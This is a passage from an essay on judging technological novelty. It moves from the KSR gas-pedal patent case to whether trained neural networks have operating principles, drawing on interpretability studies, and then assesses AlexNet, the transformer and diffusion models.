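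The case was about gas pedals. In older cars, pressing the pedal pulls a cable that opens valves in the engine. When carmakers began to control these valves by computer, they needed an electronic sensor to detect the pedal's position. Other inventors had designed pedals that drivers could move closer to their feet. In Asano's design, one pivot stayed fixed when the driver adjusted the pedal, while in Redding's the pivot moved too. Rixon put a sensor in the footpad of an adjustable pedal, but the wires chafed as the pedal was pressed and released. Smith's patent recommended attaching the sensor to a fixed part of the pedal assembly to prevent this.

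Steven Engelgau then patented an adjustable pedal with a sensor on a fixed pivot. KSR, a Canadian manufacturer, added a modular sensor to its own adjustable pedal for General Motors trucks. Teleflex, which held the license to Engelgau's patent, sued KSR.

The patent office had earlier rejected a broader version of Engelgau's claim, which didn't mention a fixed pivot, as an obvious combination of Redding and Smith. It allowed the version that specified a fixed pivot, because Redding's pivot moved. As with the clocks, a more detailed description changed the verdict. Engelgau's application hadn't listed Asano's pedal, and the examiners didn't consider it.

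A district court found the claim obvious, but the Court of Appeals reversed. It reasoned that Engelgau wanted a simpler, smaller and cheaper electronic pedal, while Asano wanted one that took the same force to press wherever the driver set it. The court concluded that a designer with Engelgau's problem had no reason to start from Asano's design.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that any need known in the field could supply the reason for a combination, whatever Engelgau was trying to do. Kennedy described the ordinary designer as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton." Carmakers were switching to computer-controlled engines, so designers had a strong incentive to add sensors to existing pedals. A designer who started with Asano's pedal and wanted to keep the wires from moving would put the sensor on the fixed pivot.

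The two higher courts considered the same earlier pedals and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they chose different purposes. But the choice of purpose can't be the whole explanation, because according to the Supreme Court, the district court also asked too narrow a question and still got the right answer.

The predictability test can distinguish between combinations of old parts. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that a battery invented by Adams was not obvious. It used water instead of acid, and its electrodes were magnesium and cuprous chloride instead of zinc and silver chloride. Earlier work had warned of risks with such electrodes, and the parts worked together unexpectedly well. In 1969 the Court rejected a patent on a paving machine combined with a radiant-heat burner, because the machine and the burner each did only what they would have done separately.

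A result can be surprising without a new principle. Adams's battery still got its current from a chemical reaction between two electrodes, so Arthur could call it an improvement. The results of a new principle can also be predictable. Any doctor who saw Röntgen's first X-ray pictures could guess that the method would show a broken bone. The legal test is closer to Polanyi's logical gap than to Arthur's criterion.

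The law specifies the terms of the comparison more fully than debates about inventions in AI usually do. A written claim identifies the device, and the judges assess it as of a stated date and from the viewpoint of a stated observer. In the pedal case, the observer had a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent industry experience, and was familiar with pedal controls.

### Would independent judges agree?

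A verdict can depend on purpose and level without being arbitrary. Whether a town is to the north depends on where you stand, but everyone who stands in the same place gets the same answer. Judgments of novelty would be principled in this sense if people working separately usually agreed when given the same purpose, level and earlier technology for comparison.

Researchers could test this by giving several engineers and historians descriptions of, say, 100 technical changes. One group would get only the question "Is this a new principle?" A second would also get the purpose, the level and the earlier technology. A third would get all of that plus a rule about how much detail to include, such as the rule about limits. The descriptions should leave out names and commercial results where possible, because people who know that a device became famous may find it more original. The Supreme Court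 warned of a related problem, hindsight bias, which makes an invention look obvious afterward.

The researchers would have to correct for agreement by chance. Suppose two coders each say "new principle" for 20% of the changes. If they answered independently at random, they would both say yes 4% of the time and both say no 64% of the time, so they would agree on 68% of the changes. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, compares the agreement they actually reach with this figure:

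κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agree on 84% of the changes, κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

If kappa were low in the first group and high in the second, most disputes about novelty would come from unstated purposes and levels, and people could settle them by stating both. If kappa rose only in the third group, the wording of the principle would be the main problem. If it stayed low in every group, Arthur's criterion would depend too much on who applies it to be useful for deciding whether AI needs a new principle.

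Neither the pedal case nor van Gorp's study measures agreement, which would require several people to rate the same innovations independently. The Supreme Court justices deliberated together, and van Gorp's project used the categories to select four cases, not to compare separate coders' answers. *A Structural Approach to Assessing Innovation* develops measures of an innovation's locus, type and characteristics. Separating locus from type is useful because raters could then agree on where a change occurred while disagreeing about how new it was.

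High agreement among the coders would still not be enough. Everyone who ranks inventions by the distance between their patent codes gets the same ranking, yet the patent on recombinant DNA ranks low. The verdicts would also need to predict something the coders hadn't seen, such as whether engineers had standards to work from, or whether companies that knew the old design struggled with the new one.

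## Whether trained AI systems have operating principles

Arthur, Vincenti and Polanyi developed their ideas from machines such as radar sets, propellers and clocks, in which somebody chose every part. Training produces the weights of a neural network without anyone choosing them. This raises the question of whether an AI system has an operating principle at all, which comes before the question of whether that principle is new.

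### Effects that aren't physical

For Arthur, algorithms are technologies, and the effects that technologies exploit can be mathematical. His example is heterodyning, which shifts a radio signal's frequency. Suppose a station broadcasts at 1,000 kilohertz and the radio multiplies the signal by its own wave of 1,455 kilohertz. The result contains the difference between the two frequencies, 455 kilohertz, and their sum, 2,455 kilohertz, and a filter keeps the difference. By adjusting its own wave, the radio can move any station to 455 kilohertz, so the remaining circuits only need to handle one frequency.

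Deep learning also exploits a mathematical effect, that a small enough step against the slope lowers the error on the training examples. The more important effect is that large networks trained this way also do well on examples outside the training set, since a network that only memorized its training examples would be of little use. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), they do better on new examples than classical theories of learning can guarantee or explain. No method can learn from completely arbitrary data, so deep learning must rely on some structure that text, images and sound have in common.

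Researchers know this effect mainly from experiments, whereas radio engineers could prove theirs on paper. Arthur allows this, because he only requires an effect to be reliable. For example, Röntgen used X-rays to photograph bones years before physicists established what X-rays were.

### The training procedure and the learned mechanism

*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) contrasts conventional design, in which engineers use their knowledge of the problem to work out a solution, with machine learning, in which they let the data "dictate algorithms and solutions."

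This leaves the training procedure and the learned mechanism as the two things that could have a principle. People design the training procedure to produce a network that works. The learned mechanism is the calculation by which the finished network does a particular task.

The training procedure has a principle in Arthur's sense, which is to adjust a general-purpose network until it fits many examples and rely on the fit to extend to new ones. People had this idea and built technology around it. It is harder to say whether the mechanism the network learns has a principle, because Arthur's principles are ideas, and a network can learn to add numbers without anyone having an idea of how it will do so. The learned mechanism resembles a molecule that a chemist finds by random screening, a case Arthur's theory doesn't cover. The screening equipment, like the training procedure, is an ordinary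 technology even if nobody knows why the molecule works.

For Polanyi, something can have an operating principle without a designer, as long as its parts have functions that people can discover. In *The Study of Man* (1959), he extended operational principles to the organs of the body. Nobody designed the valves of the heart, yet a physiologist can explain that they keep blood from flowing backward. Polanyi seems stricter in a passage that Beira quotes, where he says that a machine has "a specifiable reason for every step of the procedure and every part." If the maker must have had that reason in mind, no trained network qualifies, but Polanyi did not require this of organs.

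### Adding numbers on a dial

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to discover such functions by working out what calculation a trained network performs. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77% and 98% right.

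Inside these models, each number corresponds to a position on a line and on several dials, which make a full turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The models add two numbers by adding their angles. For example, in 27 + 38, on the dial that turns every 10 numbers, 27 is at 252° and 38 is at 288°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the dial that turns every 100 numbers, the angles are 97.2° and 136.8°, which add up to 234°, the position of 65.

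A pattern like this might exist in a model without affecting its answers. To check, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, then on a second sum with a different first number. During the second run, they replaced the model's internal state at that number with the state from the first run, which pushed the model toward the first sum's answer. When they copied only the part of the state that the line and dials captured, they got about 86% of the effect. Removing the line and dials did roughly as much damage as removing the whole state.

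They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers' dials into the dials for the answer. They suspect that the models use an identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Adding with dials relies on a trigonometric identity closely related to the one behind heterodyne radio. In both cases, multiplying two waves produces a wave whose angle is the sum of theirs. If the dial account is right, gradient descent produced models that use an effect radio engineers had exploited decades earlier. But other researchers have found small networks that add in a different way, and the dials may be only one of several methods these models use. The dial account also fit multiplication, integer division and simple equations less well.

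### Knowing when a line is full

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a more complete mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts text has to predict the breaks. A person can do this easily by looking at the page, but the model receives only a list of tokens.

The model keeps a running count of the characters in the current line by adding up the lengths of its tokens. It also estimates the width of earlier lines. Several attention heads (the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens) compare the two to estimate how much room is left. Later layers compare this room with the length of the likely next word. If the word won't fit, the model predicts a line break.

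Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the count inside the model without changing the text, and this changed where the model broke the line. They also used the account to find a way to make the model err. Files that list changes to computer code use "@@" to mark a place where counting may need to restart. When the researchers put "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, some attention heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had a much smaller effect.

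This is the sort of explanation Polanyi wanted, since it describes how the parts serve a purpose and how they can fail. But it is incomplete, because Gurnee and colleagues didn't determine how the model combines the widths of earlier lines into one estimate. They say their geometric method takes researchers a lot of time and is straightforward only for quantities people already know to look for.

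Once people have described a mechanism, they can try to design with it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports training a language model to arrange its character counts along an idealized helix, a curve much like the one in Claude. The mechanism was usable as a design target, but the resulting model's line breaks were off by 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for a model trained directly on the task.

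### A reason for every weight

Explaining how a model does one task is much less than giving a reason for every part of the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the problem easier by training small models in which most weights had to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this with 12 small parts and 9 connections. One part detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. When the researchers froze everything else in the model at its average value, the model still did the task almost perfectly.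 When they removed these parts instead, its performance collapsed.

But the four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9. The other 32 presumably matter for other text. Gao and colleagues also hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They think such models are unlikely to ever match the most capable ones, because they are extremely inefficient to train and run.

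Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, came closer to testing Polanyi's condition. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, and the researchers checked the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

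A weight with three clear uses could fail the test because no single short rule covers them all. A weight can also pass without any explanation of what it does, as long as the rule identifies when it matters. Individual weights may also be the wrong level at which to look for reasons. A clockmaker can give a reason for every gear but not for every grain of brass in it. The dials and character counts are spread over many weights, and they have identifiable functions even if most of those weights don't.

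At least some learned mechanisms have operating principles in the sense Polanyi applied to organs. The evidence covers only a few simple tasks, so it falls far short of showing that everything a language model does has a principle people could state.

### Is AI development normal design?

Developers who build a language model today usually choose a transformer, next-token prediction and gradient descent, and they have good reason to expect the result to work. This is normal design by Vincenti's test, because they know at the start how the training procedure works and how to set it up.

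The distinction between new principles and new combinations is more useful when applied only to the training procedure, where people make the choices. One could argue that every trained network is a radical design, because the developer doesn't know how the finished network will do most of its tasks. But then the hundredth network from the same procedure would be as radical as the first, and all trained networks would fall into the same category.

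*Developing a Grounded View of AI* (Mao and Hong, 2025) gives a different reason to doubt that AI is ordinary engineering. Engineers normally check a product, such as a bridge or a propeller, against a specification, but nobody can define in advance the expected output for most of the things people might ask an AI system. The difference is smaller for tasks such as arithmetic or programming, where a checker can often identify a right answer.

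Much of the work on training looks like the propeller tests at Stanford. Developers vary the size of the network, the amount of data and the size of each gradient descent step, and measure what happens. They can use small models to choose settings for large ones, as Durand and Lesley did with their three-foot propellers. Normally the best step size changes as a network gets wider. Simon and colleagues describe a method that adjusts the step by a power of the width, so that the best setting on a narrow network stays close to the best on a wide one. Its mathematics concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

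### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws are the best-known result of this kind of systematic variation. In the simplest form, if L is a model's error on new text and C is the amount of computation used to train it, then

L = a × C⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − b log C, so the results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Similar laws relate the error to the amount of data and the size of the network.

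If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89. An error of 3.00 falls to 2.67, and another tenfold increase brings it to 2.38. Halving the error would take about a million times as much computation. The law therefore predicts steady progress that requires rapidly increasing amounts of computation. A developer can fit the line to small training runs and use it to estimate the error of a large one before starting it.

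The law predicts the error but not what the model will be able to do. Mao and Hong similarly say that scaling laws don't explain how a system's behavior corresponds to the real problems people want to solve. Each law also holds only within a family of architectures, so developers can't use it to predict how well a different design would do, just as engineers couldn't use the propeller tests to describe a jet engine.

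Researchers also don't know why the error follows a power law or what determines b. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, most of which involve the structure of the data, but none can reliably predict b for realistic systems. Developers often use scaling laws to predict the results of training runs larger than any so far, but like propeller data from low speeds, a scaling law may fail outside the measured range. Without a theory that covers the larger runs, no one can tell from a straight line on a graph whether there is a limit ahead, and people who believe in a limit can't yet calculate where it is.

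### The alchemy dispute

Researchers had argued publicly about this lack of theory in December 2017, at NIPS, a major machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award there for an older paper, and Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly.

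Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* (LeCun), he argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. He compared Rahimi's complaint to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz," who helped develop the theory of heat and energy after Watt built his engine. LeCun also thought the attitude was dangerous, because a preference for methods with mathematical guarantees had led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years.

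Rahimi and Recht replied in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Recht, 2017) that they hadn't meant "alchemy" as an insult and weren't asking for less invention. They mainly wanted better experiments, of the kind physicists use to explain complex systems, rather than more theorems. They also complained that practitioners adjust an architecture until gradient descent can train it, so a method that reduces training error faster may produce a worse model. This makes it hard to treat the network's design and its training method as separate components.

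LeCun's history is mostly right, but the airplane example also supports Rahimi and Recht, since the Wrights made up for the lack of an adequate theory with careful experiments. In a later talk, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed removing the parts of an algorithm one by one to see whether it still worked. In effect, they were asking for Polanyi's specifiable reasons for the training procedure, which people had designed.

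Simon and colleagues returned to the comparison with alchemy in 2026. They are optimistic that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, but they say the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science" and that theory plays little role in everyday practice.

They also describe cases where part of the theory exists. One concerns the size of the gradient descent step, which the earlier single-weight network illustrates. Small steps moved its weight w from 1 toward 3, where the error, (2w − 6)², is lowest. With a step of 0.3 times the slope, w jumps to 5.8, farther from 3 than it started, and each later jump is larger. The largest step that works depends on how sharply the error curves. The curvature here is 8, so training diverges if the slope is multiplied by more than 2/8, or 0.25.

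In large networks, this sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches about 2 divided by the step size, and then stays close to that value. Researchers can explain fairly well why it stops rising there and why training doesn't fail, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks. This understanding is much better than alchemy, but it is far from a theory that someone could use to choose which architecture to build.

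### What carries over to software

Arthur's criterion applies to training procedures with little change. A training procedure has a purpose and exploits reliable effects, and people write down the ideas behind it, so a historian can ask whether an idea was new for that purpose. Vincenti's distinction also applies, because developers either have an established recipe or they don't. The combination view fits too, since a training procedure has parts that people can list and exchange, although the parts are not fully independent.

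Learned mechanisms fit Arthur's, Vincenti's and Polanyi's accounts of technology less well than designed mechanisms do. In Arthur's account, each component has its own task, but even in Gao and colleagues' simplified models, a single component can have connections that serve other tasks. Vincenti's distinction does not apply, because no designer knows or assumes anything about the mechanism beforehand. Polanyi's idea of an operating principle fits best, although establishing one takes months of work, even for a task as small as breaking a line of text.

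An AI system could acquire a new principle without anyone having a new idea. For example, a network trained by a familiar procedure might learn to plan by a method that no person had thought of. It would be hard to tell whether this had happened, because researchers would have to recover the mechanism and compare it with those in earlier networks, most of which nobody has examined. Claims of novelty in AI are easiest to check when they concern the training procedure, because papers and code record what changed in it.

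## Four changes in AI tested against the criteria

A fair comparison of the three views applies the same steps to every case: fixing the purpose and the level, identifying the effect that the technology exploited before and after the change, dating the components, and finding out what the designers knew when they started. Published papers make this mostly possible for four well-known changes in AI: AlexNet, the network that won an image recognition contest in 2012; the transformer of 2017, which is the hardest of the four to classify; diffusion models, which generate images and date from 2015 and 2020; and the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025.

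### A bottleneck in translation

The transformer's designers built it for machine translation. In 2014 the newest translation programs used recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarizes the sentence so far. At each word it computes a new state h from the previous state and the word x:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

One recurrent network, the encoder, read the English sentence and passed its final state to another, the decoder, which wrote the French translation word by word. The final state had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck. They kept the encoder's state at every word and let the decoder use all of them through a method now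 called attention. Before writing each French word, the decoder scored every position in the English sentence for relevance, turned the scores into weights that add up to 1, and took the weighted average of the states.

With attention, the system scored 26.8 on the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human translations. The same kind of system without attention scored 17.8 and did much worse on long sentences. In a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, it translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French that meant "depending on his state of health." The version with attention showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. An older program that translated phrase by phrase scored higher overall, at 33.3, but after longer training the attention system was slightly ahead on sentences without rare words.

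In Arthur's terms, this was structural deepening, because the recurrent networks remained the main component and attention was a subsystem added to overcome one of their limitations.

### How attention works

Three years later, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and threw out the recurrent networks. Their transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by three tables of learned weights to get three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents. The formula is

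Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results (the dot product). dₖ is how many numbers each key has. The softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

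Suppose a network is processing the words "the river bank" and has to work out what kind of bank this is. The query for "bank" is (2, 1, 0, 0), and each value is a single number that says how closely the word is connected with water:

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| river | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 10 |
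| bank | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 2 |

The weighted average of the values is about 7, while "bank" alone had a value of 2. The network can use the difference to treat this "bank" as the edge of a river. In a real network, the queries, keys and values come from weights that gradient descent finds, and nobody chooses them by hand.

Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the numbers in the queries and keys are random with a typical size of 1, their dot product has a typical size of √dₖ, which is 8 for the 64-number keys in the smaller of the two main transformers. Scores that large would put nearly all the weight on one token, making the slopes used in gradient descent almost zero.

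That transformer does this eight times in parallel in each attention layer, with different weights each time, so that different "heads" can pick out different relationships. The formula does not account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a code for each position, made of sines and cosines of different frequencies. These codes closely resemble the dials that language models learn to use for numbers.

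### What they removed

A recurrent network can't process the thousandth word of a text until it has processed the first 999. This wastes most of the power of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Vaswani and colleagues noted that others had made recurrent networks more efficient, but that the "fundamental constraint of sequential computation" remained. During training, a transformer processes all the words at the same time. It also connects the first word to the thousandth directly, while a recurrent network has to preserve the information through 999 updates.

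The drawback, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, is that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, because the network compares all pairs of positions. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 10,000 tokens has 100 million. This hardly mattered for translation. With n tokens, each represented by d numbers, an attention layer takes roughly n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². For a sentence of 50 tokens and d = 512, attention takes about a tenth as many operations.

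The argument against recurrence resembles the one about propeller tips, since a bigger or better-tuned version of the recurrent networks of 2017 would still have had to work through the text in order. Those networks applied a nonlinear function to the state at every step, but a recurrent network can do without one. If the update only multiplies and adds, so that hₜ = a × hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, then two updates combine into one, h₂ = a² × h₀ + a × x₁ + x₂. A computer can therefore work on separate stretches of text at the same time and join the results. Researchers later built language models with recurrent layers of this kind.

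### Where the parts came from

Apart from attention, the transformer's most important borrowed parts are residual connections and layer normalization. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced residual connections for image recognition in 2015. A layer with a residual connection adds its input x to its result F(x), so it outputs x + F(x) instead of F(x) alone. This helps gradient descent adjust the early layers. If each of 20 layers halved the slope on its way back, less than a millionth of it would reach the first layer, but the added x gives the slope a path along which it doesn't shrink. Layer normalization, which Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2016, shifts and rescales a list of numbers to a standard average and spread. For example, it turns (1, 3, 5) into about (−1.2, 0, 1.2).

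Self-attention, which relates the words of a text to each other rather than to a text in another language, was also about a year old. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) describes how researchers had built it into a type of recurrent network.

Even the removal of recurrence had precedents. Two translation systems, ByteNet in 2016 and ConvS2S in 2017, had replaced recurrent networks with convolutions, which combine each word with its near neighbors. Like the transformer, they processed all positions in parallel, but they needed more operations to relate words farther apart. In 2016 Ankur Parikh and three colleagues, including Jakob Uszkoreit, had used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Uszkoreit then proposed replacing recurrence with attention in the transformer.

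Vaswani and colleagues therefore claimed only that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first system to turn one sequence into another by self-attention alone, without recurrence or convolution.

### The results in 2017

On the standard English-to-German test, the larger of the two transformers scored 28.4. The best earlier score was 26.4, from a group of convolutional networks that took more than three times as much computation to train. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training on eight GPUs, using less than a twentieth of that group's computation.

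The English-to-French results were less one-sided. The paper reports the larger transformer's score as 41.8 in its table but 41.0 in its text. The best earlier single system scored 40.6 and the best group of systems 41.3, so only the higher figure beats both. The smaller transformer scored 38.1, lower than several older systems.

Vaswani and colleagues also tested variants of the smaller transformer on other German translations, where the original scored 25.8. One attention head instead of eight gave 24.9, and 32 heads gave 25.4. Two layers instead of six gave 23.7. Training without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to stop it from memorizing, gave 24.6. Letting the network learn its own position codes made almost no difference.

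None of these tests removed the residual connections or the normalization, and none restored recurrence. The case against recurrence therefore rests on comparing whole systems that were built by different teams and differ in many other ways. The results show that the complete design worked better and trained faster, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from dropping recurrence and how much from the borrowed parts.

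### A new principle or a bigger memory

The purpose here is to relate the words in a text to each other. Recurrent networks did this by carrying a running summary from word to word. The transformer exploits a different effect: a trained network can find the relevant words at any distance by comparing learned queries and keys. This was a new principle at least for translation, and probably for processing sequences in general. With little tuning, a transformer also came close to the best programs at working out the grammatical structure of English sentences.

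Other descriptions of the transformer make its principle sound older. In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that the transformer "surprised quite a few" by building large networks as "stacks of associative memory modules." An associative memory finds an item by its content rather than its address. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats attention as a set of parallel key-value memories, which separate what the network retrieves from where it finds it. But researchers had already built "memory networks" that stored information this way. According to Vaswani and colleagues, a 2015 version had done well at answering simple questions and predicting text. If LeCun's description states the principle, the transformer improved on those networks by stacking more memories and training them faster.

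Both descriptions are accurate. One way to choose between them is to ask which explains the limits that better parts can't remove. A recurrent network's memory has a fixed size, which explains why it lost the ends of long sentences. A transformer that is writing text keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text, and so does the computation needed for each new word. The description "It looks things up in a memory that grows with the text" explains these limits and distinguishes the transformer from the recurrent translators, but not from the memory networks of 2015. So there is a good case that language processing got a new principle between 2014 and 2017, but a weaker case that the principle arrived with the transformer. Arthur could accept this, since he thinks of invention as a process that several people can share.

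If the purpose is instead to predict the next token, the transformer is an improved part, or in Henderson and Clark's terms a modular innovation. Like the recurrent translation models of 2014, it writes each word by predicting it from the words before it, and it learns by gradient descent to give the right word a higher probability.

Vincenti's test also gives two answers, because the translator as a whole was a fairly normal design but the layer inside it was radical. Vaswani and colleagues already knew how to train a translator, and they kept the usual arrangement of encoder and decoder. They had little to guide them in designing the layers, and a note in the paper credits Niki Parmar with designing and testing "countless model variants."

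### AlexNet

AlexNet's purpose was to name the object in a photograph. Its designers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million labeled training images. A program missed an image if none of its five guesses was correct. The Toronto entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, missed 15.3% of the images, and the runner-up missed 26.2%. A single network of the standard design missed 18.2%.

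The runner-up described each image using features that people had designed, then sorted the descriptions with a trained classifier. AlexNet learned both the features and the classifier from the images. It is a convolutional network, which slides small patterns of weights across the image, so an edge detector works equally well anywhere in it. The first layer has 96 such patterns, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colors, or about 35,000 weights in all. Connecting every input to every unit in that layer with a separate weight would take almost 44 billion weights.

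Nearly every part of AlexNet was older than the network itself. Kunihiko Fukushima had published an ancestor of convolutional networks in 1980, and LeCun's group had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits by 1990. Backpropagation goes back to the 1970s and 1980s. AlexNet's units turn negative results into zero, as Vinod Nair and Hinton had proposed in 2010, and in one test this let a network learn six times faster. ImageNet dates from 2009. Dropout was the newest part, from earlier in 2012. The Toronto group combined these parts with two GPUs made for video games and trained the network for five to six days.

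By Arthur's test, AlexNet looks like an improvement. Researchers had already used convolutional networks to recognize objects in images, including LeCun's group in 2004 and Dan Cireşan and colleagues in 2011. AlexNet could be called the first to apply the principle to large photographs in a thousand categories, but if purposes are defined that narrowly, almost any success would count as an invention.

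The designers seem to agree. The 2017 journal reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* adds that neural networks had disappointed people in the 1980s because they needed far more labeled data and computation than were available. It credits Fei-Fei Li and the others who built ImageNet with supplying "the essential missing ingredient." Before ImageNet, many researchers had concluded that deep networks were too difficult to train. They mistook a limit of the available components for a limit of the principle, as engineers had with the gas turbine.

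Whether AlexNet was a normal or a radical design in Vincenti's sense depends on whose knowledge is considered. The Toronto group knew how convolutional networks worked and roughly what they should look like, so to them AlexNet was closer to a very large normal design, although they had no guarantee that a network with 60 million weights would learn well. Most people in computer vision believed that a vision system had to be carefully designed by hand, and to them AlexNet would have been a radical design. At about the time of AlexNet, a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

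### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, took the idea from physics, where researchers had studied gradual processes that turn one probability distribution into another. They exploited a mathematical effect: when noise is added to an image in small steps, undoing a step takes the same simple form as the step itself. A network therefore only has to learn how to undo small steps, rather than how to make a whole picture at once.

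In the 2020 version, the training data come from the formula

noisy pixel = √a × original pixel + √(1 − a) × noise

where a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise builds up. Suppose the original pixel is 0.8, a is 0.25 and the random noise happens to be −1. The noisy pixel is then 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 = −0.47. The network sees the noisy picture and has to guess the noise, and gradient descent reduces the squared error of the guess. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeats the same routine 1,000 times. The network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts a small part of it and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise.

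Statisticians had used similar chains of small steps since at least 2001, but to evaluate a model they already had. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues made the end of the chain the model itself. The main alternatives worked differently. Adversarial networks, for instance, produce a picture in one pass and are trained to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. The 2015 paper meets Arthur's criterion about as clearly as any work in AI, since it applied a principle from elsewhere to a purpose nobody had used it for.

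The method's early pictures weren't very good, and when Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) returned to it five years later in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, they knew of no demonstration that it could produce high-quality images. They made two main changes. Their network predicted the noise instead of the slightly cleaner picture, and their error measure gave less weight to pictures with very little noise, so training concentrated on the harder ones. They used a standard set of small photographs to measure how far the statistics of the generated images were from those of real ones. Predicting the noise made almost no difference to this distance (13.5, compared with 13.2 for the older target). Adding the new weighting reduced it to 3.2, which was better than most published results for any kind of model. The system also used an existing type of image network, and self-attention and position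 codes from the transformer.

Ho and colleagues also showed that their method was mathematically equivalent to one that Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had published in 2019. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) describes that method as learning a gradient, in effect the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. LeCun describes diffusion as a version of the denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore damaged inputs. A diffusion network only has to bring the picture closer to the original. Making new pictures by restoring pure noise in many small steps was a new idea in 2015, although the idea of restoring damaged data was older.

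Arthur would count the 2015 work as the invention and the 2020 work as an improvement. Both were radical by Vincenti's test, because Ho and colleagues had the principle but no arrangement they could expect to work well. They had many choices and justified the ones they made by simplicity and results. The Wrights had been in the same position with Cayley's principle. By 2021 researchers were doing something closer to normal design. For example, they changed how the model handles randomness in each step, which cut the number of steps about tenfold with little loss of quality.

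### Learning from checked answers

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, but it published few details. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so its models are easier to classify.

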